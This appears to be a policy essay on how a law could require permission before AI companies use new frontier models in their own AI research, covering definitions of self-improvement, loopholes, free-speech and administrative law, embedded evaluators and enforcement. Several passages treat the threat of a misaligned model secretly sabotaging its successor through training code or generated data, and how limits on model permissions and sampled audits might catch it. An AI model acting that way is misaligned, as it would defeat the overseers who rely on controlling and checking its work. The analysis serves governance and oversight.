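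A complete rule has to specify which models it covers, which uses it restricts, how much human involvement it requires, and when the duty begins.

### What "self-improvement" should mean

The term "recursive self-improvement" comes from theory and was not designed for use in a statute. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects published definitions going back to 1965. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the term to an AI designed to understand and modify itself. In 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the gains compound. A law based on the maximalist version would not restrict anything companies do today. The prosaic version describes the pace of a whole company, so no particular act would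 break a law based on it.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. The answer matters for Khanna's bill, which would ban models that recursively self-improve. When Claude writes training code for a later Claude, its own weights stay the same, so a company could argue that the model has improved a different model rather than itself.

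*What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* separates two meanings. In the "easy" one, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In the "hard" one, an AI changes its own design, not just the values of its weights, while keeping the same memories and goals. Most of the proposed rules are about the easy kind, for which "self" is a poor description.

Very broad readings have the opposite problem of covering too much. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as saying that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already happening. The article adds that OpenAI credited GPT-5.3-Codex with helping to build itself, and that a Google DeepMind model made its own training more efficient. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) treats self-improvement as the field's main goal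 from the beginning and counts the ordinary training of weights as an early form of it, so a ban that broad would forbid machine learning.

Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, wrote a November 2026 post about what to call recursive self-improvement and how to approach it. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the post in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Ball's essay from earlier that year, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, uses the term to mean the leading American companies automating large fractions of their research and engineering, which is fairly easy to observe. Ball predicts in the essay that each company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that nearly all of these workers will be AI agents.

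This definition would suit a regulator better than "self-improvement", because an auditor can at least estimate how much of the research AI does. But automation is gradual, so the definition doesn't specify when a company first needs permission.

Mowshowitz agrees that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, but still finds it useful to talk about a point when it has clearly begun in earnest. That is precise enough for a forecast, but a company's lawyers need to know whether a particular job is allowed to start. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has an $875,000 grant to work on governing such systems, reports that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring.

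### How much people must take part

Some definitions depend on whether a person is involved. Governor Newsom's recommendation concerned a model that designs its successor without human input. Taken literally, a single sentence from a researcher asking for a successor that is better at mathematics would count as human input. Amodei's description of the far end of the spectrum also mentions human understanding, which is a more demanding criterion, but inspectors can't tell from a log whether it is met.

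Cotra's milestones for automation, which Cunningham quotes, are more exact. Applied to AI research, "adequacy" is the point at which a company could just barely make progress with no people. At "parity", losing the AI would slow research more than losing all the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed research up. Each milestone depends on what would happen if a company dismissed all its researchers or switched off all its AI. No company will try either, so a regulator would have to estimate the answer. Even METR's assessment of how much progress had sped up at Anthropic, a somewhat simpler question, gave a wide range.

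Human involvement doesn't necessarily slow research, either. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* recommends that people and AI do AI research together, from coming up with ideas to running experiments, and predicts that this will be faster as well as safer. If so, a rule that applied only when no human took part would exempt the quickest route to more capable AI. That might be acceptable to a legislature worried mainly about people losing track of the research, but it would be a serious gap if the rule were meant to slow the research.

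### Which model, and from which day

The next difficulty is deciding what counts as a new model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan point out that companies also make models by fine-tuning existing ones, combining them, or surrounding them with other software. The rule would be unworkable if every small change produced a new model, but a looser definition could easily miss a change that mattered.

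Laws often use the computing power spent on training to decide which models to cover, but it can be counted in several ways. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and an older model uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to write its training data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the new model passes a limit of 10²⁶ only if the operations used to write the data count. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether to count runs that crash and restart, and experimental techniques that turn out not to help. Two states could answer differently, so the same model could be covered in one and not in the other.

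They raise a harder case from AI research. A covered model discovers a much more efficient design, and the company uses it to train a successor using less computing power than the law's threshold. The successor then discovers another. The most capable models may fall outside the law if it ignores where their designs came from. But if the law covers every model descended from a covered one, it will eventually cover almost everything the company builds, and somebody will have to decide how much of each discovery came from the model and how much from a person.

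A rule based on Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" would not require counting operations, but it would invite disputes about which test to use. If the law used Anthropic's test of how well models could substitute for its researchers, Mythos 5 would not have to wait, because it scored slightly below Mythos Preview.

Capability also depends on how a company runs the model. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies have built models that do better when they have longer to work on a problem. A company could therefore get much better research without changing any weights, by giving an approved model ten times as much thinking time or having dozens of small models work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that a group of small models is less dangerous than one large model.

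Deciding when the duty begins can be just as hard. If models come to learn continuously from their work, training never ends. A waiting period that restarted with every update would keep the model out of research permanently, while one that never restarted would let the company change the model completely without another wait. Comparing each version with what the company had several months earlier, as elifland and romeo suggest, deals with this fairly well.

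Training can also be research. A company that wants a model to be good at AI research will have it practise AI research tasks during reinforcement learning. If some of these tasks are real open problems, the model may find a useful training method before anyone has formally started using the model. A licensing or approval requirement that began only at the end of training would not cover that discovery.

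### Six activities under four definitions

Suppose a company has just trained a model and has six jobs for it. The table shows whether each job meets each of four definitions, read in their ordinary meaning, though a court might disagree with some of the answers.

| Job | A model building its successor without human input (Newsom's recommendation) | Research aimed at improving future models' capabilities (Anthropic's 14-day trial) | Any use that enhances future frontier models' capabilities (Amodei's proposed law) | Computing power spent on making models more capable (Larsen and Dean's cap) |
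|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning chip code | No | Unclear, because the aim may be to cut costs | Yes, if the next training run benefits | Counts, but uses very little |
| Filtering training data | No | Depends on what the filter is for | Depends on what the filter does | Counts if the filter is for quality |
| Running training experiments overnight | No, if a person chose them | Yes | Only if an experiment helps | Counts, and may use a lot |
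| Doing safety research that also raises capability | No | Probably not | Yes | Doubtful, so it would count under Westover and Sheffield's approach |
| Helping staff with training software | No | Unclear, because much of it is maintenance | Yes, if it improves the next model | Counts, but uses little |
| Generating training data for the next model | No | Unclear, because this may be production and not research | Yes | Counts, and may use a lot |

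Newsom's definition covers none of the six jobs, even though they make up a large part of what a research agent can do for a company. It could apply only if the company combined such jobs and let the model direct them.

Amodei's wording covers nearly all of them. That might be reasonable for the chip code. If a model makes the code run 25% faster, a training run that would have taken 100 days takes 80. The company gains as much as if it had bought a quarter more chips, even though nobody has changed the next model's design. But the same wording could be disruptive when applied to the coding assistant. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and engineers would have to track which changes might eventually help a future model.

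A test based on effects would also leave nobody sure, before the overnight experiments run, whether they are legal, because most experiments fail and a failed one may not enhance anything. A legislature could fix this by covering work that is *likely* to enhance future models, but somebody would then have to judge the likelihood.

Anthropic's own rule depends on the aim of the research, which people at least know in advance. This works well for the overnight experiments. It works less well for data filters, because a company can use the same program to remove instructions for making weapons or to pick out the best explanations of mathematics. Safety research is even harder to classify. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and also made chatbots far more useful. Exempting such work would remove some of the rule's effect on speed, but including it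 would delay research that could make the next model safer.

Generating training data may be the most worrying of the unclear cases, because a misaligned model could use the data to pass on its goals directly. A company could say that producing data on an established system is manufacturing, not research. An outside supplier might also produce the data. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that sells AI companies simulated workplaces for training agents. For instance, an expert in corporate buyouts designs a task with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI agents can help with much of this work, including interviewing the expert. If the supplier uses the AI company's newest model for this, a rule on internal use doesn't apply.

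Other definitions are broader or vaguer than these four. ControlAI's prohibition on AIs improving AIs would probably forbid all six jobs, whichever model did them. Senator Josh Becker's bill would cap computing power for AI systems "building more capable successors", according to The San Francisco Focal, but "building" might mean doing the whole job or helping with part of it. Courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous statute by looking at its purpose. Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* describes the bill's aim as making sure that AI safety keeps pace with innovation, which favours a broad reading but doesn't settle any of the six cases.

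SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice mostly avoid sorting jobs this way. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk from any internal use, and the Code addresses whether a model is *capable* of automating AI research. These broad terms do little harm in rules that mainly require companies to assess and report. An approval requirement written as broadly would stop most of a company's work until the authority replied.

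The definition is hard to write partly because legislators have two dangers in mind. The first is the misuse of models that can accelerate AI progress, a risk described by Google DeepMind and quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). The chip code and the overnight experiments matter a lot for that danger. The second is that a model secretly sabotages its successor. For that, the training software and the generated data matter more, even if they don't speed anything up. One definition is unlikely to suit both dangers, so a law might do better to treat them separately.

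### Keeping to the words and defeating the purpose

A company that wanted to avoid a rule could start by relabelling its work. It could describe work on making training cheaper as cost control, and a better training method as a way to make models more reliable. Under Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on capabilities work, a company that used its full allowance and relabelled work worth another 10% of its computing power would be devoting 25% to capabilities, two-thirds more than the cap allows.

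A company could also keep the forbidden new model out of research and use a slightly older one instead, after training it on answers the new model gave during ordinary product work. This training, called distillation, would give the old model some of the new one's ability, while its name and perhaps its original training date stayed the same. A rule based on age alone would miss this, but one that also compared the model's current abilities with its abilities several months earlier should catch it.

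People could also carry ideas from the new model to the old one. A researcher might ask the new model a general question about unstable training, then have the old model implement the answer. It would be hard to prove that this broke a rule. However, it is slow, because a person can pass on only a few ideas an hour, while thousands of agents could be running experiments. This loophole is therefore not very useful for routine engineering, but it could be valuable if the new model had one excellent idea.

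Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability in an AI system brings stricter regulation, companies have a reason not to look for one or tell anyone about it. The public relies heavily on companies for this information, so a badly chosen trigger for regulation could leave everyone knowing less.

Many employees would have to hide forbidden research, but a company can use these methods openly. Its lawyers can adopt a favourable interpretation of the rule and defend it in court. Better monitoring will not prevent this unless the rule also lets somebody reject the interpretation.

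### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the rules mainly on the company rather than on its models or how it uses them. They suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Their sample wording covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better.

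They compare AI developers with banks. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve each product. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as well. AI development seems closer to banking. Supervising the developer also covers dangers that no single model creates, such as another country stealing a poorly guarded algorithm, or two models that are dangerous only in combination.

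Under this approach, a company would report regularly on major new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models, so nobody would have to decide whether a modified model counts as new. Between reports, the company would disclose major decisions likely to produce a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it described them as releases, updates or new kinds of training.

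A test based on spending would also cover some of the well-funded start-ups that escape SB 53's revenue test, since a company with nothing to sell might still spend more than $1 billion on research. A company probably couldn't avoid the spending test by splitting into two parts that each spent $600 million, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat businesses under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a split would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

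But a permission rule also has to specify what the company needs permission to do. Using Ball and Ramakrishnan's phrase "major decisions" would bring back many of the same disputes. Vague wording causes little trouble under a reporting requirement, because a company can report a doubtful case and carry on, but under an approval requirement each doubtful case could mean weeks of delay. Their paper doesn't recommend a licence, and presents possible requirements ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

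Licensing the whole research operation, as pathogen law does, would reduce disputes about what counts as using AI for AI research, because they could arise only over the activities on a short list.

The approach does less to address companies behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to developers too small and numerous for such a law, and they have no very good answer for that case. A spending limit could also become outdated if AI agents let a small company do research that once required a large staff, though it might still spend heavily on chips.

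### Computing power, access and judgement

Auditors can measure computing power without having to judge anyone's intent. This measure works best for the overnight experiments and the generated data, which can use a lot of computing power, but badly for the chip code, because a small job can speed up an enormous training run. Someone must also still decide which jobs count as AI research, unless the law limits all of a company's computing, including what it uses to serve customers.

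Spending on AI could be a useful warning signal. Willison (2026) describes a chart showing that AI spending per researcher roughly quadrupled between July and late August, and guesses that staff had just gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, spending data revealed an important internal deployment without anyone having to define AI research. Changes in price or fashion could also cause such a jump, so it would be a better reason to inspect than to forbid anything.

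Another option is to keep a new model away from all staff except those who test and secure it. Inspectors would check who had access rather than why each person used it, so relabelling a job wouldn't get around the restriction. All six jobs would have to wait, as would harmless work, such as answering customers' questions, and safety research that needed the new model. The delay might be tolerable for a few weeks, since staff would keep the previous model, but a year would be much harder to justify.

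Willison also quotes a proposal that the laboratory with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. This is supposed to stop the frontier from advancing, by definition, and to keep any company from gaining too much power. The first claim seems wrong, because the second-placed company could use the best model to overtake the leader, which would advance the frontier. The leader could also keep working with its own second-best model. The proposal might still spread power more evenly, but it would need an agreed ranking, and companies would have an incentive to come a close second.

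A narrower option is to limit a new model's permissions, as Apollo's playbook suggests. The law could bar the model from changing the software that trains its successor, adding to the successor's training data or starting a large training run, all of which can be observed. These limits would do more to prevent sabotage than to slow AI research, because a person could still copy the model's suggestions by hand. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks the related question of which configurations of AI systems call for stronger safeguards.

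Finally, the law could set a general standard and let an assessor apply it. Assessors embedded in the company could see what a model was doing, whatever the company called it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. Assessors couldn't examine thousands of jobs a day, but they could rule on types of work and check a sample. They could classify chip tuning as permitted maintenance, then change the classification if the gains became large.

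Companies would then be less certain what the law allowed. Amodei, as Lifland quotes him, wants government decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Publishing the rulings, with trade secrets removed, would help by showing other companies how the authority interpreted the standard. The rulings would matter even more under the federal bills that include prison sentences. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so a flexible standard that works for licensing might be too vague to support a conviction.

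## Whether a permission rule could be made and enforced

In 2026 the US government decided when the public could use some of the most capable AI models, although no law required companies to get its permission. The episode gives some idea of how a permission rule might work and what goes wrong when officials improvise one. But the decisions concerned public release, and apparently left companies free to use the same models in their own AI research.

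### Permission without a licensing law

On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the framework would give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

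Ten days later, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. The government was deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could get early access, and when everyone else could use it. OpenAI could in theory have refused the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

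This is a fair description of the government's power over release, but companies had none of the protections that usually come with a licence. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the administration was still refusing three months later. A company outside the talks couldn't look up the standard its model had to meet or how long a decision should take.

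On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

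None of this is known to have required permission for internal use. The accord's internal controls might cover AI research, but a company that signed it can start without anyone's agreement. The unpublished framework could contain more. Export controls could also restrict some internal use, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export, and AI companies employ many foreign citizens. But the Center for American Progress describes only a loss of public access.

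During the 19 days when the public had no access to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic could presumably keep using them for research and use the chips that had been serving customers for other work. If a government can block only a model's release, doing so may therefore increase the company's lead over everyone else.

### Free speech

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how American courts might treat a law requiring approval to train or release a frontier model. Much of their analysis also applies to internal use.

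A rule requiring permission for a training run could be challenged on free speech grounds. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program abroad, and a federal court agreed that source code can be speech. The Supreme Court has never settled the question. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other, but not a model's weights, which only instruct a machine. They think it probably also protects text that a person uses a model to write.

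If a court treated AI research as speech, an approval requirement would be an "administrative prior restraint", a rule that speakers must get official permission first. Courts accept such restraints if the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, provides for review by a court and makes the government justify a refusal. An outright ban is closer to a classic prior restraint, which the government can defend only by showing "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. The proposed federal bans on self-improving AI would therefore be harder to defend in court than a licensing law.

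The requirement that the government justify a refusal is a problem for supporters of safety cases, who want the company to bear the burden of proof. If free-speech law applied in full, the government might not be able to lawfully refuse permission just because the company had failed to convince it that its plans were safe.

The government would probably reply that it was regulating what a model does, not what anyone says. Courts are more lenient with content-neutral rules, which apply regardless of the message. These rules need only be substantially related to an important government interest, and they don't need all the procedural safeguards. Mark and Scher point out that courts have upheld restrictions on exporting nuclear simulation software, on selling trading software and on computer files for 3D-printed guns.

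A rule about when a model may start training runs looks content-neutral, since it would apply whatever the model wrote. A test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon is more vulnerable, because it depends on what the model writes. To defend the test, the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is difficult but not impossible. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups, even about peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

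Mark and Scher worried that some courts would find loss of control too abstract, because nobody had yet shown AI causing destruction. The government could now cite the Hugging Face incident, which makes its case stronger.

### Authority, speed and fair procedure

A president can't create a lasting approval requirement alone. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to regulate a matter of great political or economic importance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in 2022 to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. In 2024 it ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers.

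Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to license frontier AI. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 order on AI, is meant to secure supplies for national defence, so using it to restrict models would be legally risky. Congress would also have to word any new law carefully to cover internal use. If the law mentioned only the "release" or "deployment" of models, a company could argue that Congress had not clearly authorised control over its in-house research.

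Even with clear authority, an agency would normally be slow to regulate. For a significant new rule, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review the draft, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer comments. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would more than quadruple in 240 days.

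Collecting the same information from ten or more companies requires a separate approval, and the steps Mark and Scher list for it add up to 268 days. The United States has fewer than ten frontier developers, but under federal regulations, a request to a whole industry is presumed to meet the ten-company threshold.

Congress could exempt the agency from all of these steps. Otherwise the agency could claim "good cause" for skipping public comment, as agencies did for about a third of federal rules in a 2012 survey. Courts have accepted this claim for a rule on revoking pilots' licences, issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but a court rejected it for the mask requirement on public transport during the Covid-19 pandemic.

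An agency could decide individual applications much faster under a broad standard, because it wouldn't need a new rule for each decision. But the broader the standard, the less likely a court is to accept it as clear.

The law must also treat companies fairly. Someone who already holds a licence can usually demand a hearing before the government takes it away, as the Supreme Court held in a 1971 case about a driving licence. A first-time applicant has a weaker claim to a hearing. In emergencies, officials can act first and hold the hearing later, as they do when they seize diseased food. Mark and Scher recommend licences that expire unless renewed, and a clear statement of when a company gains any right to proceed.

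A company's legal rights matter more when a rule restricts internal use than when it restricts training. Courts are unlikely to recognise a right to develop a model that doesn't yet exist, but a company asking to use a finished model has already paid for it. A law should therefore state that permission to train a model gives no right to use it for AI research. Mark and Scher do not settle whether the government might have to compensate a company that is refused permission for what it spent on the model.

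The table applies their reasoning to the main designs.

| Design | Free speech | Authority and speed | Fair procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban until safeguards exist | Most vulnerable, because it forbids the work outright | Can start without detailed rules | Few individual decisions to challenge |
| Approval requirement | Defensible with clear standards, quick answers and court review | Needs detailed standards that the agency can update | Refusing a first permission is easier than withdrawing one |
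| Power to block | Defensible with the same safeguards, and the government already has to make the case | Can work case by case | Stopping work under way may require a hearing first, except in an emergency |
| Waiting period or cap written into law | Probably least vulnerable, since it ignores what the model writes | Can start at once, but Congress has to set the number or let an agency change it | Same rule for everyone, with few individual decisions |

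A waiting period or cap therefore looks easiest to defend in court. An approval requirement could also survive, particularly if the agency had to answer by a deadline. Congress would have to decide whether a company could go ahead if the agency missed that deadline. If it could, the agency would still be able to block the company by answering in time, but the company would not always need its approval.

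### A government power to block internal use

In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei first proposed giving the government the power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Two days later, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models without such a law.

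In November Amodei extended the proposal to the training and internal deployment of frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Since the company could go ahead unless the government objected, the rule's value would depend heavily on how quickly the government acted. Suppose an agency takes 45 days to read a company's risk assessment, ask questions and order it to stop. If the model began AI research on the first day, it has had 45 days to change its successor's code and training data. Under an approval requirement, the same review would have delayed the company's use of its new model by 45 days without making the public less safe.

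The proposed waiting period would largely solve this problem, because it would give the agency time to decide. Without one, the power to block would work best for dangers that build up slowly or become obvious after an incident.

Someone would still have to decide which risks are unacceptable. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with giving the government this power, but prefers that to leaving disputed decisions to the companies. A company receives much of the profit from going ahead, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

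Governments have interests of their own, including military uses of AI and staying ahead of China, so officials might approve something reckless. But the power to block a project doesn't let them force a company to continue it. A dangerous project would go ahead only if both the company and the government let it, so even a badly run agency is unlikely to make a catastrophe more likely by approving too much. The greater risk is that it refuses projects unfairly or unnecessarily. Such refusals could also make everyone less safe if officials held back the most careful company and let a careless one overtake it.

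### How anyone would notice a breach

Suppose a company has to keep a new model out of AI research for 60 days, but a team uses it to design training experiments in the third week. The company's servers record which model answered each request and which account sent it, and the computing cluster records the resulting jobs. Somebody with access to both sets of records could find the breach in an afternoon, but nobody outside the company can see either.

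Embedded evaluators are meant to provide that access. In his September essay, Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both the training process and finished models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun this work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with those colleagues.

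METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but can require it to remove some kinds of sensitive information. METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions, and whether its findings depended significantly on what was removed.

This access has already proved useful. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the same report. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. The public statement was not false, but it gave a misleading impression that nobody outside the company could have corrected without this access.

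Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR.

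The last objection is the most serious for a permission rule. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and its regulator can order it to change its behaviour. METR publishes its conclusions, whereas bank examiners' findings are usually confidential, so the public learns more under the current arrangement than it does from bank supervision, but the government has much less control.

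Banking also shows that access isn't enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

A law could fix some of the weaknesses by giving evaluators a right to stay, having the agency choose them and setting rules on conflicts of interest. It should also let them report everything to the agency in confidence, including anything the company removes from the public version. It would have to cover every frontier developer. As of mid-October, OpenAI had still not published a plan for bringing in evaluators, although Altman had praised the idea.

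Six evaluators can't read everything that thousands of agents do, but they can check a random sample. If 1% of the jobs in a company break the rule and the evaluators check 50 jobs a day, they have a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of picking at least one forbidden job on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. But they must also recognise the breach. If the company has disguised its work so well that the evaluators recognise only one forbidden job in ten, their chance of catching one within five days falls to 22%.

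More staff would help, and so would better definitions and tools. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter for evaluation in general, as well as access.

### Staff and money

An approval requirement needs an agency that understands the applications. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, notes that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in companies and universities and scarce in the federal government. Smith considers the Department of Commerce, which tests AI models and runs export controls; the Department of Energy, which has national laboratories and powerful computers; and a new agency. Whichever Congress chose would need computing power for tests and its own technical staff, and Smith suggests that speed may matter most.

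The cost need not be large. If five companies each applied for permission to use four new models a year, and ten specialists spent three months on each application, the reviews would take 600 months of work a year, or 50 full-time jobs. Stationing six evaluators at each company would bring the total to 80. At $500,000 a person, including overheads, the staff would cost $40 million a year. That is four times the $10 million maximum that Congress set aside in 2024 for the AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but tiny compared with what the companies spend.

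The estimate assumes that the agency judges models or broad types of work. If it had to approve individual experiments, no plausible budget would be enough.

Hiring is a bigger problem than funding. The normal federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, and a leading AI company may pay an experienced researcher several times as much. Congress has dealt with similar problems by letting the main bank regulators set their own pay scales and by having the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. An AI agency could do both, though it would still lose some staff to the companies they had supervised.

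Licensed outside organisations could do part of the work, as Amodei proposes. But if a company chose and paid its own assessor, the assessor would have a reason to be lenient. METR avoids this by relying on donors instead, but it isn't clear that philanthropy could pay for permanent teams at every developer. It seems better for developers to pay a fee to the agency, which would then assign the assessors.

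### Capture by the leading companies

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. They can afford lawyers and safety teams that smaller companies can't, and their staff know enough to influence the standards. Smith, who favours licensing, also warns that overly complex rules could lock in a few powerful companies.

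Parts of the plan don't fit this explanation well. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei opposing both. Amodei thinks federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed.

A rule on internal use is also less useful for keeping competitors out than a rule on release, because it restricts companies with unreleased frontier models and would hardly affect a start-up building products on public models. A spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would exempt small developers altogether.

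The concern is more convincing for a company that has nearly caught up. The leaders used their best models freely for years, but a challenger might now have to wait for permission just when a much better model could put it ahead. To reduce the leaders' advantage, the agency could judge all applicants by the same published standard and keep people with a financial interest in any developer out of its decisions. The leading companies could still have more influence over how Congress wrote that standard.

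### China and work moving abroad

The effect on competition with China depends on how long approvals take. In the earlier example of a waiting period, keeping a new model out of research for 60 days set a company back by 12 days. If four models a year each took 60 days to approve, the company would lose 48 days a year. The AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months, so approvals alone would use it up in two and a half to five years. If each model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 120 days a year and the lead would last one to two years. Both estimates assume that China continues at its present pace. If the authority refused approval outright, the delay would have no such limit.

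Amodei thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions and should use export controls to slow China. The November essay also welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Lifland doubts that domestic precautions will be enough, because if making superintelligence safe takes many years, no American lead would be long enough and the United States would need an agreement with China. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it was serious, then negotiate. If negotiations failed, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

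Applications for permission would also be attractive to spies, since they would describe the best unreleased models and how companies use them. Keeping the most sensitive evidence on each company's premises, where evaluators could read it, would be safer than collecting it all in a government office.

A company might avoid the rule by moving its AI research abroad. If the law covered only work done in the United States, a foreign subsidiary could run the same agents on rented chips. Congress could instead cover any model that an American company controls, wherever it runs. The government could also require an export licence for sending the weights abroad, and the June order suggests that it is willing to use that power.

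Stopping researchers from leaving to start a new company in another country would be harder. They would need enormous numbers of advanced chips, many of which the United States can restrict, and they would have to leave their old employer's models behind. An exodus is therefore unlikely in the first year or two, although a strict rule that lasted a decade would give other countries time to attract researchers. A state law would face a more immediate problem that a federal rule would avoid, because a Californian company could move some of its research to Texas without changing its staff's nationality or needing an export licence.

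### Secret or arbitrary decisions

The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could abuse the power to approve models for political ends. It could give a new model to one party before an election and withhold it from the other, delay a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model says. The Center notes that the administration at the time was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk".

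The think tank still accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. A company that has displeased the president would probably be better off under such a law than under the unpublished 2026 framework.

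These protections would need to be stronger for internal use. When the government withdraws a public model, millions of customers notice within minutes. If it tells a company to keep an unreleased model out of its research, outsiders may never find out, and the company may stay silent because it needs approval for its next model. Favouring a competitor would be even harder to detect, since an official could approve one application in a week and leave another for three months without refusing either.

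Congress could require the agency to publish every decision within a few weeks, stating how long it took and leaving out technical details. Orders to stop could expire unless a court extended them. Judges could examine secret evidence in private, as they already do in national security cases. The agency would still have to make difficult judgements, but a company could compare its treatment with its competitors' and challenge any difference.
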